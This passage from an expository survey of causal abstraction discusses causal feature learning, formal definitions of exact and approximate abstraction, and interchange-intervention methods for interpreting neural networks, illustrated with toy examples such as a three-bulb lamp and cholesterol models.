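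More importantly, nobody intervened on the winds, so the study found observational classes, not causal ones. The theorem would justify merging some of these classes only after experiments, which scientists could perhaps run in a climate model. The theorem also assumes no feedback, but sea temperatures affect the winds by changing the air pressure. Chalupka and colleagues discuss both limits, yet they also write that wind patterns in the same class are guaranteed to have the same effect on the temperature class. There is no such guarantee when there is feedback and the classes are only estimates. The study does show that the method can recover a category that climate scientists had found by other means.

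### Job training and newspapers

Huang and colleagues applied causal feature learning to data from an American job-training programme that assigned people to training at random. They grouped participants by age, education and whether they had received the training, so that each group contained people with similar prospects of a change in income. Trained and untrained participants under 20 often fell into the same group, which suggests the training did little for them. A standard regression supported this, with older participants gaining significantly more from the training.

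However, only the training was randomly assigned. The groups may help to show who benefited from it, but they don't show how changing someone's education would affect her income, because education and income may share hidden causes. Huang and colleagues warn that without random assignment, differences between groups could reflect who chose to take part.

Huang and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which researchers gave some of 3,347 people a free subscription to the liberal *Washington Post* or the conservative *Washington Times*. In the original analysis, both newspapers appeared to make readers more liberal, though neither effect was statistically significant. When they replaced background variables such as age and voting history with the learned groups, the *Times* appeared to make readers more conservative. They suggest that the groups and the original variables account for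 different parts of the variation in the data. But since the researchers assigned the newspapers at random, adjusting for background variables should mainly reduce noise. A small estimate that changes direction is therefore weak evidence that the learned groups are better variables.

Changes in income are continuous, but the original theory requires discrete variables. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the outcome into intervals and prove that the theorem still holds. The causal partition then depends on the intervals. If a researcher treats every rise of less than $5,000 as the same outcome, a programme that raises everyone's income by $500 counts as having the same effect as one that raises it by $4,500.

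### How close is close enough?

Estimates from finite data are almost never exactly equal, so researchers have to decide which differences to ignore. Even a fixed tolerance may not determine the classes. Suppose we ignore differences of up to 0.05, and three images have effects of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38. The second image is close enough to merge with either of the others, but those two are too far apart to merge with each other. The classes a clustering algorithm produces therefore depend on the algorithm and its settings. In the neuron simulation, Chalupka and colleagues started with too many clusters and merged those whose probabilities differed by less than a threshold. They say that in practice it is best to do the merging by hand.

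Huang and colleagues prove that approximate partitions always exist, in the sense that any sufficiently large part of a class has nearly the same average effects as the whole class. This is a weak requirement. For example, if there are thousands of images and thousands of possible responses, and each image can produce only its own randomly chosen half of the responses, then the averages over large groups of images and responses are nearly equal. These images could therefore share a class even though no two have the same effect.

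Kinney and Watson propose that an agent's interests should decide which differences matter. In their smoking example, the probability of dying before 50 is 0.026 for Marlboro smokers, 0.024 for smokers of other brands, and 0.001 for non-smokers. Causal feature learning, strictly applied, distinguishes Marlboro from other brands because their effects differ slightly. For most purposes, distinguishing only between smokers and non-smokers would be better.

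Kinney and Watson's method requires a utility function, which assigns a number to how much the agent values each combination of cause and effect. It merges two outcomes if the agent values them equally whatever the cause. It merges two values of the cause if both give the agent the highest expected utility, or if neither does. In their example, the expected utility is about 1,772 for smoking Marlboro, 1,729 for smoking another brand, and 1,947 for not smoking. The method therefore merges the two kinds of smoking, since neither is the best option. It keeps death before 50 separate from death after 90, because the agent values them differently. They also prove a version of the Causal Coarsening Theorem for causes merged in this way.

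They then reanalysed the El Niño data for an imaginary agent who strongly prefers sea temperatures near 26°C. Only one wind pattern stood out, an extreme form of the westerly winds associated with El Niño. They acknowledge the objection that such a method only recovers the agent's interests and discovers nothing about the climate, but reply that scientific discovery always depends on goals. Chalupka partly agrees, since he rejects a single true set of variables and regards macrovariables as specific to a task. But in his method, the task determines which effects we study, and the causal relations determine which causes we may merge.

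Kinney and Watson's rule for causes lacks this protection against ambiguity. It leaves at most two values, one for the best options and one for everything else. Suppose a patient can take the best dose of a drug, a slightly smaller dose, or a lethal one. The rule merges the smaller dose with the lethal one, so setting the dose to "not the best" has no single effect on whether she survives. These two values are enough for a patient who only wants to know which dose to take, but not for a doctor who needs to know what will happen if the patient takes a different one.

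## When is a coarse causal model an exact abstraction of a fine one?

Causal feature learning produces one macrovariable for the cause and one for the effect, but scientists often want a coarse model with many variables, where the same variable can be both an effect and a cause. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of 99 people who vote on a proposal after a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The fine model has a variable for each advertisement, for each person's vote, and for the total number of votes in favour. The coarse model keeps the advertisement variables, replaces the 99 individual votes with the number of votes in favour in each of three groups of 33 people, and replaces the overall total with a variable for which side won.

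In such a model, the group totals must respond correctly to the advertisements, and the result must respond correctly to the group totals. Causal abstraction expresses this as the requirement that if we intervene on the fine model and then translate the outcome into coarse terms, we get the same answer as if we had translated the intervention first and carried it out in the coarse model.

### Exact transformations

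Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, gave an early definition of this kind, which they called an exact transformation. It compares two structural causal models, each with a list of allowed interventions. Two functions connect them:

- τ, the alignment map, translates each state of the fine model into a state of the coarse model.
- ω translates each allowed intervention on the fine model into an allowed intervention on the coarse model. Every allowed coarse intervention must be the translation of at least one fine intervention, so that there is some way to carry it out.

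The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if, for every allowed fine intervention i,

τ(P_fine(do(i))) = P_coarse(do(ω(i))).

The left side is the probability distribution we get by carrying out the intervention i in the fine model and applying τ to the results. The right side is the distribution we get by carrying out the translated intervention in the coarse model. When the two are always equal, we say that intervening and coarsening commute.

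In this invented example, a lamp has three bulbs, each with its own switch. The variable x1 is 1 if the first switch is on and 0 if it is off, and likewise for x2 and x3. The brightness is Y = x1 + x2 + x3. People flip the switches at random. The coarse model has only two variables, the number of switches that are on (S) and the brightness (Y), with the equation Y = S. The alignment map τ adds x1, x2 and x3 to get S and leaves Y unchanged. The allowed fine interventions are doing nothing and the eight ways of setting all three switches at once.

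Three of those eight settings translate into do(S = 1):

| Switches (x1, x2, x3) | S | Brightness with equal bulbs | Brightness if the third bulb counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With equal bulbs, each setting gives S = 1 and Y = 1, as the coarse model predicts for do(S = 1). The two models also agree for the other values of S. They agree without any intervention as long as S in the coarse model has the same distribution as the sum of the randomly flipped switches. If so, the coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one.

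If the third bulb is twice as bright as the others, no coarse model with S and Y can be exact, because do(S = 1) leaves open which bulb is on. Rubenstein and colleagues explain the problem with total cholesterol in the same way. We can fix the lamp model by replacing S with x1 + x2 + 2x3.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove a more general result about averages. Suppose there are n causes and m effects, and each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise. If every cause has the same total weight, a, across all the effects, then a model of the average cause and the average effect is exact for interventions that set all the causes, all the effects, or both. The average effect is then na/m times the average cause, plus noise. (The original paper omits the n, but Beckers and Halpern give the correct coefficient.) The lamp has n = 3, m = 1 and a = 1, so its brightness is three times the average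 switch position. When the third bulb counts double, the total weights are 1, 1 and 2, so the theorem does not apply.

Besides adding variables up, an exact transformation can drop variables that affect nothing else in the model, or replace a process that unfolds over time with a model of where it settles. Suppose two adjoining rooms warm each other, and each room's temperature depends on what both temperatures were a minute earlier. This minute-by-minute model has no causal loops, because earlier temperatures affect only later ones. If the temperatures settle, a model of their final values can be an exact transformation of it, for interventions that hold a room at a fixed temperature throughout. The coarse model does have a loop, because each room's final temperature depends on the other's. Rubenstein and colleagues see this as one way to make sense of causal models with loops, which are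 otherwise hard to read as a sequence of events.

### Adding one intervention to another

Rubenstein and colleagues also require ω to preserve the order of interventions. One intervention comes before another if the second sets all the variables that the first sets, to the same values, and possibly sets others too. For example, do(x1 = 1) comes before do(x1 = 1, x2 = 1), because someone who has turned on the first switch can turn on the second without undoing anything. The translations of these interventions must be in the same order or be identical.

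Suppose that all the switches start off, instead of being flipped at random. Turning on the first switch then has the same result as do(S = 1), and turning on the first two has the same result as do(S = 2). The order requirement still stops us from adding both interventions to the allowed list, even though all the probabilities match. In the fine model, turning on the first switch comes before turning on the first two, because the second intervention only adds to the first, but do(S = 1) does not come before do(S = 2), because they set the same variable to different values.

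Without this requirement, we could even confuse an undisturbed system with a disturbed one. In one of Rubenstein and colleagues' examples, two quantities always cancel, so their sum is zero unless someone intervenes. Holding the second quantity at zero makes the sum vary with the first. A coarse model in which the sum normally varies can match both cases, but only if we translate doing nothing as do(sum = 0) and holding the second quantity at zero as doing nothing.

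### Why Beckers and Halpern wanted a stricter definition

Beckers and Halpern object that exact transformations can hold between unrelated models. Suppose a model of the tides and a model of a lamp each have fixed noise, and the only allowed intervention on either is to do nothing, so each model is always in a single state. If τ maps every state of the tide model to the lamp model's actual state, then the lamp model is an exact transformation of the tide model. A similar map in the other direction makes the tide model an exact transformation of the lamp model.

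Beckers and Halpern trace the problem partly to probabilities, which can hide differences between models. Suppose the lamp's third bulb counts double, but nobody ever turns it on, and the allowed interventions leave it off. The model Y = S is then exact, although it is wrong about the third bulb. To prevent this, they define a uniform transformation, which must be exact for every probability distribution over the fine model's noise. Under some of these distributions, the third switch is on, so Y = S fails.

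They incorrectly say that this also excludes the pair of unrelated models. Because τ sends every fine state to the same coarse state, the match holds whatever the fine model's probabilities are. Their later condition, that τ must reach every state of the coarse model, does exclude the pair.

They also worry that modellers can choose ω separately from τ. We can illustrate their example with two houses. In one, a switch controls a lamp, and the allowed interventions set the switch. In the other, the switch and the lamp are not connected, but the allowed interventions always set both to the same position. Let τ leave every state unchanged, and let ω translate "set the switch" into "set the switch and the lamp". The models of the two houses are then uniform transformations of each other, although only one contains a causal connection.

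A coarse model can also contain more detail than the fine one. Beckers and Halpern add a switch variable to a model. The enlarged model behaves like the original while the switch is on and arbitrarily while it is off. If τ maps only to states where the switch is on, and no allowed intervention turns it off, the enlarged model counts as a uniform transformation of the original.

### Three stricter relations

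Beckers and Halpern solve this by deriving ω from τ. To translate a fine intervention, we ignore the equations and list every fine state in which the chosen variables have their new values. We then apply τ to each state in the list. If the resulting coarse states are exactly those compatible with some coarse intervention, that intervention is the translation. Otherwise, the fine intervention has no translation.

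For the lamp, setting the switches to 1, 0 and 0 allows every coarse state with S = 1, whatever the brightness. These are the states compatible with do(S = 1), so the intervention translates to do(S = 1). Setting only x1 to 1 allows S to be 1, 2 or 3. No coarse intervention allows exactly those values, so do(x1 = 1) has no translation. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) also avoids choosing ω separately, but does so by replacing structural equations with a framework in which a single map also determines how the effects of interventions translate.

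A coarse model is a **τ-abstraction** of a fine one if it meets three conditions:

1. τ reaches every coarse state.
2. Each setting of the fine model's noise corresponds to a setting of the coarse model's noise that gives matching results under every allowed intervention, and every setting of the coarse noise corresponds to at least one fine setting.
3. The allowed coarse interventions are exactly the translations of the allowed fine ones.

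This excludes the two houses. Since τ leaves every state unchanged, "set the switch" must translate into itself, which has no effect on the unconnected lamp. It also excludes the master switch, because τ maps no state to one in which the master switch is off.

In a **strong abstraction**, we cannot choose which interventions to allow. Every coarse intervention must be the translation of some fine intervention, and the results must match for every fine intervention that has a translation. Beckers and Halpern show that this excludes some useful models, such as one that describes an object near the ground by its kinetic and potential energy instead of its mass, velocity and height. If the mass is 1 kilogram, the velocity 1 metre per second and the height 1 metre, the energies are 0.5 and 9.81 joules, and doubling the mass doubles both. But an object with a mass of 2 kilograms could have any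 pair of energies, given a suitable velocity and height, so do(mass = 2) translates to doing nothing, which cannot double the energies. The energy model is still a τ-abstraction if we allow only interventions that set mass, velocity and height together.

Strong abstraction also excludes a model that describes a 100×100-pixel picture using the number of black pixels in its upper half and the number in its left half, because it requires that each variable can be set independently of the others. The two halves share a quarter of the picture, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, the left half must contain at least 2,500 black pixels. A single count of the black pixels in the region covered by the two halves would meet the requirement.

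A **constructive abstraction** is a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable has its own group of microvariables. No microvariable belongs to two groups, although the coarse model may leave some out. The lamp model is a constructive abstraction, with the three switches in one group and the brightness in another. Beckers and Halpern conjectured, but had not proved, that strong abstractions are always constructive if they meet a few minor technical conditions. They expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful relation in practice, and it covers all three applications that Rubenstein and colleagues discussed.

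### How much depends on the allowed interventions?

The lamp example shows how much the choice of allowed interventions affects which coarse models are exact transformations. Suppose again that the bulbs are equal and people flip the switches at random.

| Allowed interventions on the switches | Exact coarse models of S and Y |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Y = S, but also a model in which the brightness determines how many switches are on |
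| Doing nothing, or setting all three | Y = S |
| Doing nothing, or setting any number of them | None |

If we never intervene, only the observed distribution has to match, and a model with the causal arrow reversed can match it. If we allow too many interventions, no coarse model is exact. For example, turning on just the first switch makes S equal to 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. This differs from the distribution of S when we do nothing and from any distribution we get by setting S to a single value.

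*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives a medical example in which a coarse model fits the observations but gets an intervention wrong. Patients can take two doses of a cancer drug, and the coarse model has one variable for whether they took both. The drug only helps patients from wealthy backgrounds, who are also more likely to take both doses. About 85 per cent of the people who take both recover. A coarse model that attributes this entirely to the drug matches every observed probability, but it predicts that about 85 per cent would recover if everyone had to take both doses, when only 50 per cent would. The error is in the model's equations, since a different model with the same variables gives the right answer in both cases.

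Restricting the allowed interventions can also make a coarse model exact when its variable is badly chosen. In the invented model of heart disease, a coarse model of total cholesterol is exact if all patients have the same ratio of LDL to HDL and the allowed interventions preserve it. If we also allow a diet that changes the ratio, no coarse model of total cholesterol is exact.

A claim that one model abstracts another must therefore specify which interventions it covers. Rubenstein and colleagues suppose that each intervention in a model corresponds to something people could do, at least hypothetically. Beckers and Halpern allow whichever interventions we care about, for example because they are under our control. Xia and Bareinboim allow interventions on the fine model only if they set whole groups of microvariables. They suggest that the groups may need revising if this restriction seems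 wrong for some application, so deciding which interventions matter on their approach partly involves deciding which variables to use.

Strong abstraction removes this choice, but the energy model shows a drawback. The model cannot represent a change in mass alone, which may not matter to someone who wants to know how far an object will rise if she throws it harder.

### A common framework

By 2026 there were many definitions of causal abstraction, and Lorenz and Tull (2026) observe in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that researchers had not agreed on which to use when. They show that several of these definitions have the same form. Their framework uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine. In it, we use a model to answer a set of queries, such as how the variables will be distributed if someone sets one of them. An abstraction pairs coarse queries with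 fine ones so that applying τ to the inputs and then answering the coarse query gives the same result as answering the fine query and then applying τ to the outputs. Category theorists call a family of maps with this property a natural transformation.

Lorenz and Tull distinguish two directions of translation:

- A downward abstraction translates coarse queries into fine ones. For the lamp, "set S" becomes "set all three switches", without specifying any values.
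- An upward abstraction translates particular fine interventions into coarse ones. Setting the switches to 0, 0 and 1 becomes do(S = 1). Some fine interventions, such as turning on only the first switch, may have no translation.

Exact transformations are upward abstractions, while constructive abstractions are downward ones. Every downward abstraction has an upward counterpart. Researchers usually present causal abstraction in the upward form, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is more fundamental for many definitions. For the lamp, the downward form replaces eight separate translations with one.

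The framework also includes Xia and Bareinboim's definition, under which a coarse model may match the fine one for some quantities but not others. It covers several definitions that AI researchers use to interpret neural networks, and Lorenz and Tull extend it to quantum circuits. Whether an abstraction is exact still depends on the allowed interventions, because someone has to choose the queries.

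Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter relation, mechanism-level abstraction. A constructive abstraction only has to match the fine model's results under interventions, while a mechanism-level abstraction also requires each mechanism in the coarse model to correspond to a particular arrangement of mechanisms in the fine one. They work out which groupings of microvariables make this possible, but leave open how often typical abstractions meet this requirement.

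### Testing variables and proposing them

The definitions of Rubenstein and colleagues and of Beckers and Halpern require a fine model, a coarse model and an alignment map τ. Xia and Bareinboim ask when a suitable coarse model exists, given only the fine model and a way of grouping its variables and their values. Their answer is the abstract invariance condition, which requires that if τ maps two fine states to the same coarse state, then for every setting of the noise, the fine equations produce results that τ also maps to the same coarse values. When the condition holds, a simple algorithm builds the coarse model by applying τ to the outputs of the fine equations.

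They test it on a version of the cholesterol example in which each kind of cholesterol is either high or low. The probability of heart disease is 0.9 if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 0.1 otherwise. As in the invented model, the sum of the two fails the condition and the difference passes. A simpler variable that only distinguishes high LDL with low HDL from the other three combinations also passes, and the condition gives no reason to prefer one passing variable over the other.

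The condition applies to the whole model, so adding detail to one variable can make interventions on another ambiguous. Suppose the lamp's third bulb is red and the others are white, but all are equally bright. A coarse model of S and the brightness is exact. If we add the colour of the light to the effect, do(S = 1) becomes ambiguous, since the light could be red or white. This lamp is a counterexample to Xia and Bareinboim's claim that we can always divide the values of a valid coarse model more finely and get another valid one. Keeping every fine state separate always works, and it is the only choice we can be sure of without knowing more about the fine model.

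Usually, many sets of variables give an exact abstraction of the same fine model. With three equal white bulbs, we can keep the switches separate, add up any two of them, or add up all three. All five resulting models are constructive abstractions. Every model is also an exact transformation of itself, and a model whose only variable has a single value is an exact transformation of any model. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they have no criterion for choosing among exact transformations.

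The voting example has the same problem. Beckers and Halpern group people who respond to the advertisements in the same way, such as older, wealthy voters. We could instead group them alphabetically by surname. Each group's total would still depend only on the advertisements and noise, and the winner would still depend only on the totals, so the resulting model would also be a constructive abstraction. We might prefer the first grouping because we expect older, wealthy voters to respond similarly at the next election, but that is an argument from stability.

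Constructive abstraction restricts how we can describe an agent and its surroundings. If the sugar just outside a cell's membrane belongs to the group for "the state of the fluid", it cannot also belong to the group for "the state of the cell". But the definition does not determine which group the sugar should be in, and it allows a single group to include variables from both sides of the membrane. For example, S would still satisfy the definition if two of the lamp's switches were in one house and the third were next door.

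## How is approximate abstraction measured, and when does a good score mean little?

Few useful coarse models are exact. For example, when the lamp's third bulb counts double, no model with only the number of switches on (S) and the brightness (Y) is exact, but one might come close enough to be useful. An approximate abstraction is a coarse model whose predictions are near those of the fine model. To define one, we must choose how to measure the distance between predictions and how to combine the distances for different interventions.

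### Worst error and average error

With the brighter bulb, Y = x1 + x2 + 2x3, so turning on one switch gives a brightness of 1, 1 or 2, but a coarse model has to predict a single brightness for S = 1. Predicting 1.5 keeps the worst error down to 0.5. Predicting 1 is right for two of the switches and off by 1 for the third, which raises the worst error to 1 but lowers the average error to 1/3. If we average the squared errors, which penalises large errors more heavily, the best prediction is 4/3.

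The same happens when two switches are on, so each measure selects a different coarse model. The table weights all eight switch settings equally.

| What the model minimises | Y for S = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Worst error | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst error | 0, 1.5, 2.5, 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Average error | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average squared error | 0, 1.33, 2.67, 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

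The average error also depends on how often we expect each intervention. If people who turn on a single switch choose the third one 60 per cent of the time, the prediction with the smallest average error for S = 1 changes from 1 to 2. In *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2023) define the error of an abstraction as such an average. They weight every intervention equally, but allow a modeller to give more weight to those that matter most to her.

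A low average error can hide a serious mistake. Suppose that 99 of 100 tested diets keep LDL and HDL in the same ratio, and the last one raises LDL while lowering HDL. A coarse model of total cholesterol could have a very small average error and still be dangerously wrong about the last diet. Measuring the worst error would reveal the problem, but only if that diet were included in the test.

We also have to decide what to compare. Felekis and colleagues compare the probability distributions that the two models give after each intervention. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) compare the two models' results for the same setting of the noise and then average. They build on earlier work on approximate abstraction by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern. The two methods can give very different scores. Suppose a light comes on when a hidden coin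 toss lands heads. A model in which the light comes on for tails is wrong about every toss, but it gives the right probability, 1/2, so the distance between the distributions is zero.

A small error is not enough reason to choose a set of variables, whichever measure we use, because a model whose only variable can take only one value never makes an error.

### Learning the map

Felekis and colleagues learn an alignment map from data, without using the models' equations. Their method needs the causal graphs of both models, a list of interventions, the translation of each fine intervention into a coarse one, and samples from both models with and without the interventions.

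The method uses optimal transport, which finds how to turn one probability distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible, counting both the amount moved and the distance. For each intervention, the algorithm looks for such a plan to turn the distribution over fine states into the distribution over coarse states. It then combines these plans into one alignment map. The map is stochastic, meaning that it can send a fine state to several coarse states with different probabilities.

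The distributions that one model gives under different interventions are related. When there are no hidden common causes, for example, we can calculate the effect of setting a variable from the observed distribution by removing the term for how that variable normally gets its value. Felekis and colleagues use these relations as constraints that link the plans, which might fit together badly if the algorithm worked out each one separately. They also choose a cost that reflects the known translation between interventions.

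They prove that the resulting optimisation problem is convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a solution that is only better than its neighbours. We can therefore find the best plans by the method's own standard, but even the best map may be poor. For example, if the coarse model describes total cholesterol and the diets vary, the method will still return a map, and the researcher has to check the remaining error to discover that total cholesterol is an unsuitable variable.

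By contrast, Xia and Bareinboim's abstract invariance condition guarantees that the abstraction itself is exact. But checking it requires the fine model's equations, and someone still has to propose how to group the variables and their values.

### Learning the coarse variables as well

Saulus and colleagues try to learn the coarse variables rather than take them as given. Causal feature learning does this too, but they do it for a whole coarse model. They assume that the measured variables affect one another only through a smaller number of unmeasured factors. Each factor is a function of some measured variables and affects other measured variables.

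Suppose, to invent an example, that six neurons are connected through two factors. Neurons a and b determine the first factor, which affects d and e. Neurons b and c determine the second, which affects e and f. If we knew only which neurons affect which, we would have this table:

| | Affects d | Affects e | Affects f |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | Yes | No |
| b | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| c | No | Yes | Yes |

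We can recover the factors from the table because some neurons are anchors, which contribute to only one factor or depend on only one. Neuron a contributes only to the first factor, so its row shows exactly which neurons that factor affects. Neuron d depends only on the first factor, so its column shows exactly which neurons determine that factor. Neurons c and f do the same for the second factor. Anchors are easy to spot because no other neuron has a non-empty pattern of connections strictly contained in theirs. Saulus and colleagues prove that if every factor has an anchor of each kind, the table determines all the factors' connections, except for the order in which we list the factors.

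Neuron b contributes to both factors, which a constructive abstraction would rule out. Changing b therefore changes both factors at once. But an experimenter can use a and c to change either factor without directly changing the other.

The learning algorithm uses measurements taken with and without interventions to find the graph and equations that make those measurements most probable. The graph must have no loops and not too many connections, and every factor must have anchors. The theory also assumes that we know the right number of factors.

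Saulus and colleagues prove several things about the result:

- If the measured variables really do interact through such factors, and the factors have no noise of their own, the model of the factors is a uniform transformation of the fine model. It is therefore exact whatever the distribution of the noise.
- Knowing the connections does not settle the factors' values. In general, any relabelling of a factor's values fits the data equally well. If each factor is a weighted sum of measured variables, and has a neuron like d that depends on it alone, its values are fixed up to a change of scale and starting point, like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.
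- The average error of the learned coarse model is at most a linear function of the training loss, provided the learned equations are Lipschitz. This means that a change in their inputs can change their outputs by no more than some fixed multiple.

Unlike the convexity result for optimal transport, the last result connects the fit to the data with the quality of the abstraction. But it gives only an upper bound, which can be large if the equations magnify small changes.

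In simulations with known factors, Saulus and colleagues measured how well the learned factors correlated with the true ones. The average score was 0.83 in cases where a perfect score of 1 is theoretically possible. But the true factors still scored between 0.64 and 0.70 after being randomly mixed together, so 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds. In one setting, with 16 variables and three factors, the learned factors scored 0.73 and the mixed ones 0.68. In the best setting shown beside it, with 64 variables and six factors, the scores were 0.93 and 0.69.

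They also applied the method to five small neural networks they had trained to recognise multiples of 6 below a million. A person might do this by checking whether a number is divisible by 2 and by 3. The algorithm looked for three factors in the activations of 96 neurons. On a measure of dependence that allows for non-linear relations, the factors scored 0.72 for concepts relevant to the task and 0.07 for irrelevant ones such as divisibility by 7. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, but the match with divisibility by 3 was much weaker.

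These scores show that the factors carry relevant information, but not that changing a factor would change the network's answer in the way the coarse model predicts. Saulus and colleagues leave testing this for future work.

### Interchange interventions

Other researchers do intervene on networks, but they usually start with a coarse model that someone has proposed. A neural network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron's activation is a number that depends on the activations in the previous layer. The activations are the microvariables, and the proposed coarse model is an algorithm that a person can understand. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that networks are unusually good subjects for this work. We can measure and set every activation exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

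An interchange intervention takes part of a network's state from one input and inserts it while the network is processing another. Suppose a network looks at four shapes and has to say whether two statements have the same truth value: that the first two shapes match, and that the last two match. One possible algorithm first works out whether each pair matches, then compares the answers. To test this, we could do the following:

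1. Show the network two circles and two squares. Both pairs match, so the right answer is "yes".
2. Show it an input whose first pair is a circle and a triangle, and record the part of the network's state that supposedly represents whether the first pair matches.
3. Show it the original four shapes again, but overwrite that part of its state with the recorded values.

According to the algorithm, the first pair now counts as not matching while the second still matches, so the network should answer "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Because it is an average over the chosen pairs of inputs, a high score can hide failures on some of them. It also covers only states that the network reaches for some input, or combinations of such states.

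A variable need not correspond to particular neurons. If one neuron's activation is p + q and another's is p − q, no single neuron represents p, but half the sum of the two activations does. So the alignment map for a network usually has two steps. An invertible function first converts a layer's activations to new coordinates, and the map then assigns some of those coordinates to each variable of the algorithm. The map is called linear if this function is linear, and non-linear otherwise. In distributed alignment search, researchers train this function, but not the network, so that the network's answers after interchange interventions match the algorithm's.

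### Maps that can match anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this method becomes trivial if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Every algorithm that solves the task is then an abstraction of the network, at least for interventions that use values produced by real inputs. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task and has enough neurons, arranged in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can, and that different inputs always lead to different activations in each layer. Finally, it assumes that for every possible answer, each layer has some activations that would produce it.

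The reason is roughly that an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces distinct activations, so the map can identify the input from them and return the value the algorithm assigns to it. After an interchange, the map's inverse can send each new combination of values to activations that happen to produce the required answer. The network contributes very little beyond turning those activations into an answer.

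Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of different complexity, because a theorem about which maps exist doesn't establish which ones researchers will find. Their first network had three layers and learned a numerical version of the matching task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the score for the algorithm that checks both pairs fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored the variables. With non-linear maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, so this evidence about location disappeared. The most complex maps scored over 80 per cent even on an untrained network with random connections.

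The one exception was an algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step. Even the non-linear maps scored about 50 per cent on it, no better than guessing. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, but after further tests, Sutter and colleagues suspected that their maps were not powerful enough to express it.

The second task used language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Given a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi and ends "Kristi gave it to", the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA.

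Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but Sutter and colleagues still found maps that aligned the algorithm with the models of 31 million and 70 million parameters. The alignment was 100 per cent accurate for untrained models of every size. It was somewhat less accurate for the two small models after training, perhaps because training had made the relevant information harder to extract.

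The theorem does not cover these models, because they do not solve the task. They can still score well because the map is trained on the right answers. If the map is powerful enough, it can compute the answer from traces of the names in the activations and then set the activations to values that produce that answer, so a perfect score in such a case reflects the map's power.

### Parasite features

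Allowing only linear maps rules out lookup tables, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that spurious matches can still occur. They describe a rule that English does not have, in which a verb is singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one, as in "the man next to the counter is" and "the woman next to the counter are". A model that knows English should not contain a variable that works like this.

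But it may have one direction in its activations that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. In a simplified example with invented numbers, let g be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and suppose that nothing later in the network depends on g. Let s control the verb, which is plural if s is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so s = −1 for both.

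If we describe the state by the subject's gender g and number s, changing "man" to "woman" changes g from −1 to 1 and leaves s at −1, so the verb stays singular. An equally good linear description uses g and s − g. For "man", s − g = 0. If we change g to 1 and hold s − g at 0, s becomes 1 and the verb becomes plural. The effect of changing g depends on what we hold fixed, so the link between gender and the verb comes from the choice of coordinates. A parasite feature is a spurious link of this kind between a direction that distinguishes inputs and one that steers outputs.

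This map would fail a strict definition of abstraction. Replacing the gender of "woman" with that of another "woman" changes nothing, so the network still outputs "is" where the imaginary rule requires "are". A score that only measures how much an interchange shifts the output towards the desired verb can miss this failure.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that some linear map can produce such shifts whenever the first direction separates the inputs cleanly enough relative to how far the output direction has to move. They prove a similar result for rotations, a stricter class of linear maps, under stronger conditions. A rotation has to read and write a value along the same direction, and it cannot amplify the change.

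A test of the idea in real models used a map that rotates the activations and then applies a further linear function to only two coordinates. With 400 pairs of sentences for training and 50 for testing, this map was enough to make gender control the verb in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best interventions made the intended verb form about 17 times more probable relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for a rotation alone. In GPT2-medium, the two kinds of map did about equally well.

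Their second example matters more, because no researcher would seriously propose that rule. Aaron Mueller and colleagues (2025) suggest in a benchmark that a language model might add two-digit numbers as children learn to, by carrying a one when the last digits add up to more than 9. If so, transferring the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 to 27 + 64 should lower the second answer from 91 to 81. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gets over 99 per cent of these sums right, but rotations had not revealed a carry variable in it. The slightly more flexible map appeared to reveal one.

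Sutter, Yao and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each whole number from 1 to 9. It succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every number. Since a carry in the units column never changes a sum by 3, the success with a change of 10 is poor evidence that the model adds by carrying. These results don't show that the model lacks a carry variable either, because the variable might take a non-linear form.

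### What should we require of a map?

One response is to allow only simple maps, but with each restriction we assume something about which variables are good. If each variable must correspond to its own neurons, we assume the network stores its variables in separate neurons. If we allow rotations, we assume it stores them along directions in activation space. Researchers have found evidence that networks store some information in neither way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore see a dilemma, because with linear maps we may overlook real variables, but with unrestricted maps we can find any variable we like.

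Simplicity also depends on the microvariables we start with. The ratio of LDL to HDL is not a linear function of the two amounts, but if a laboratory reports their logarithms, the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between them, which is linear. So a preference for linear maps makes sense only if we have reason to think the microvariables are on a suitable scale.

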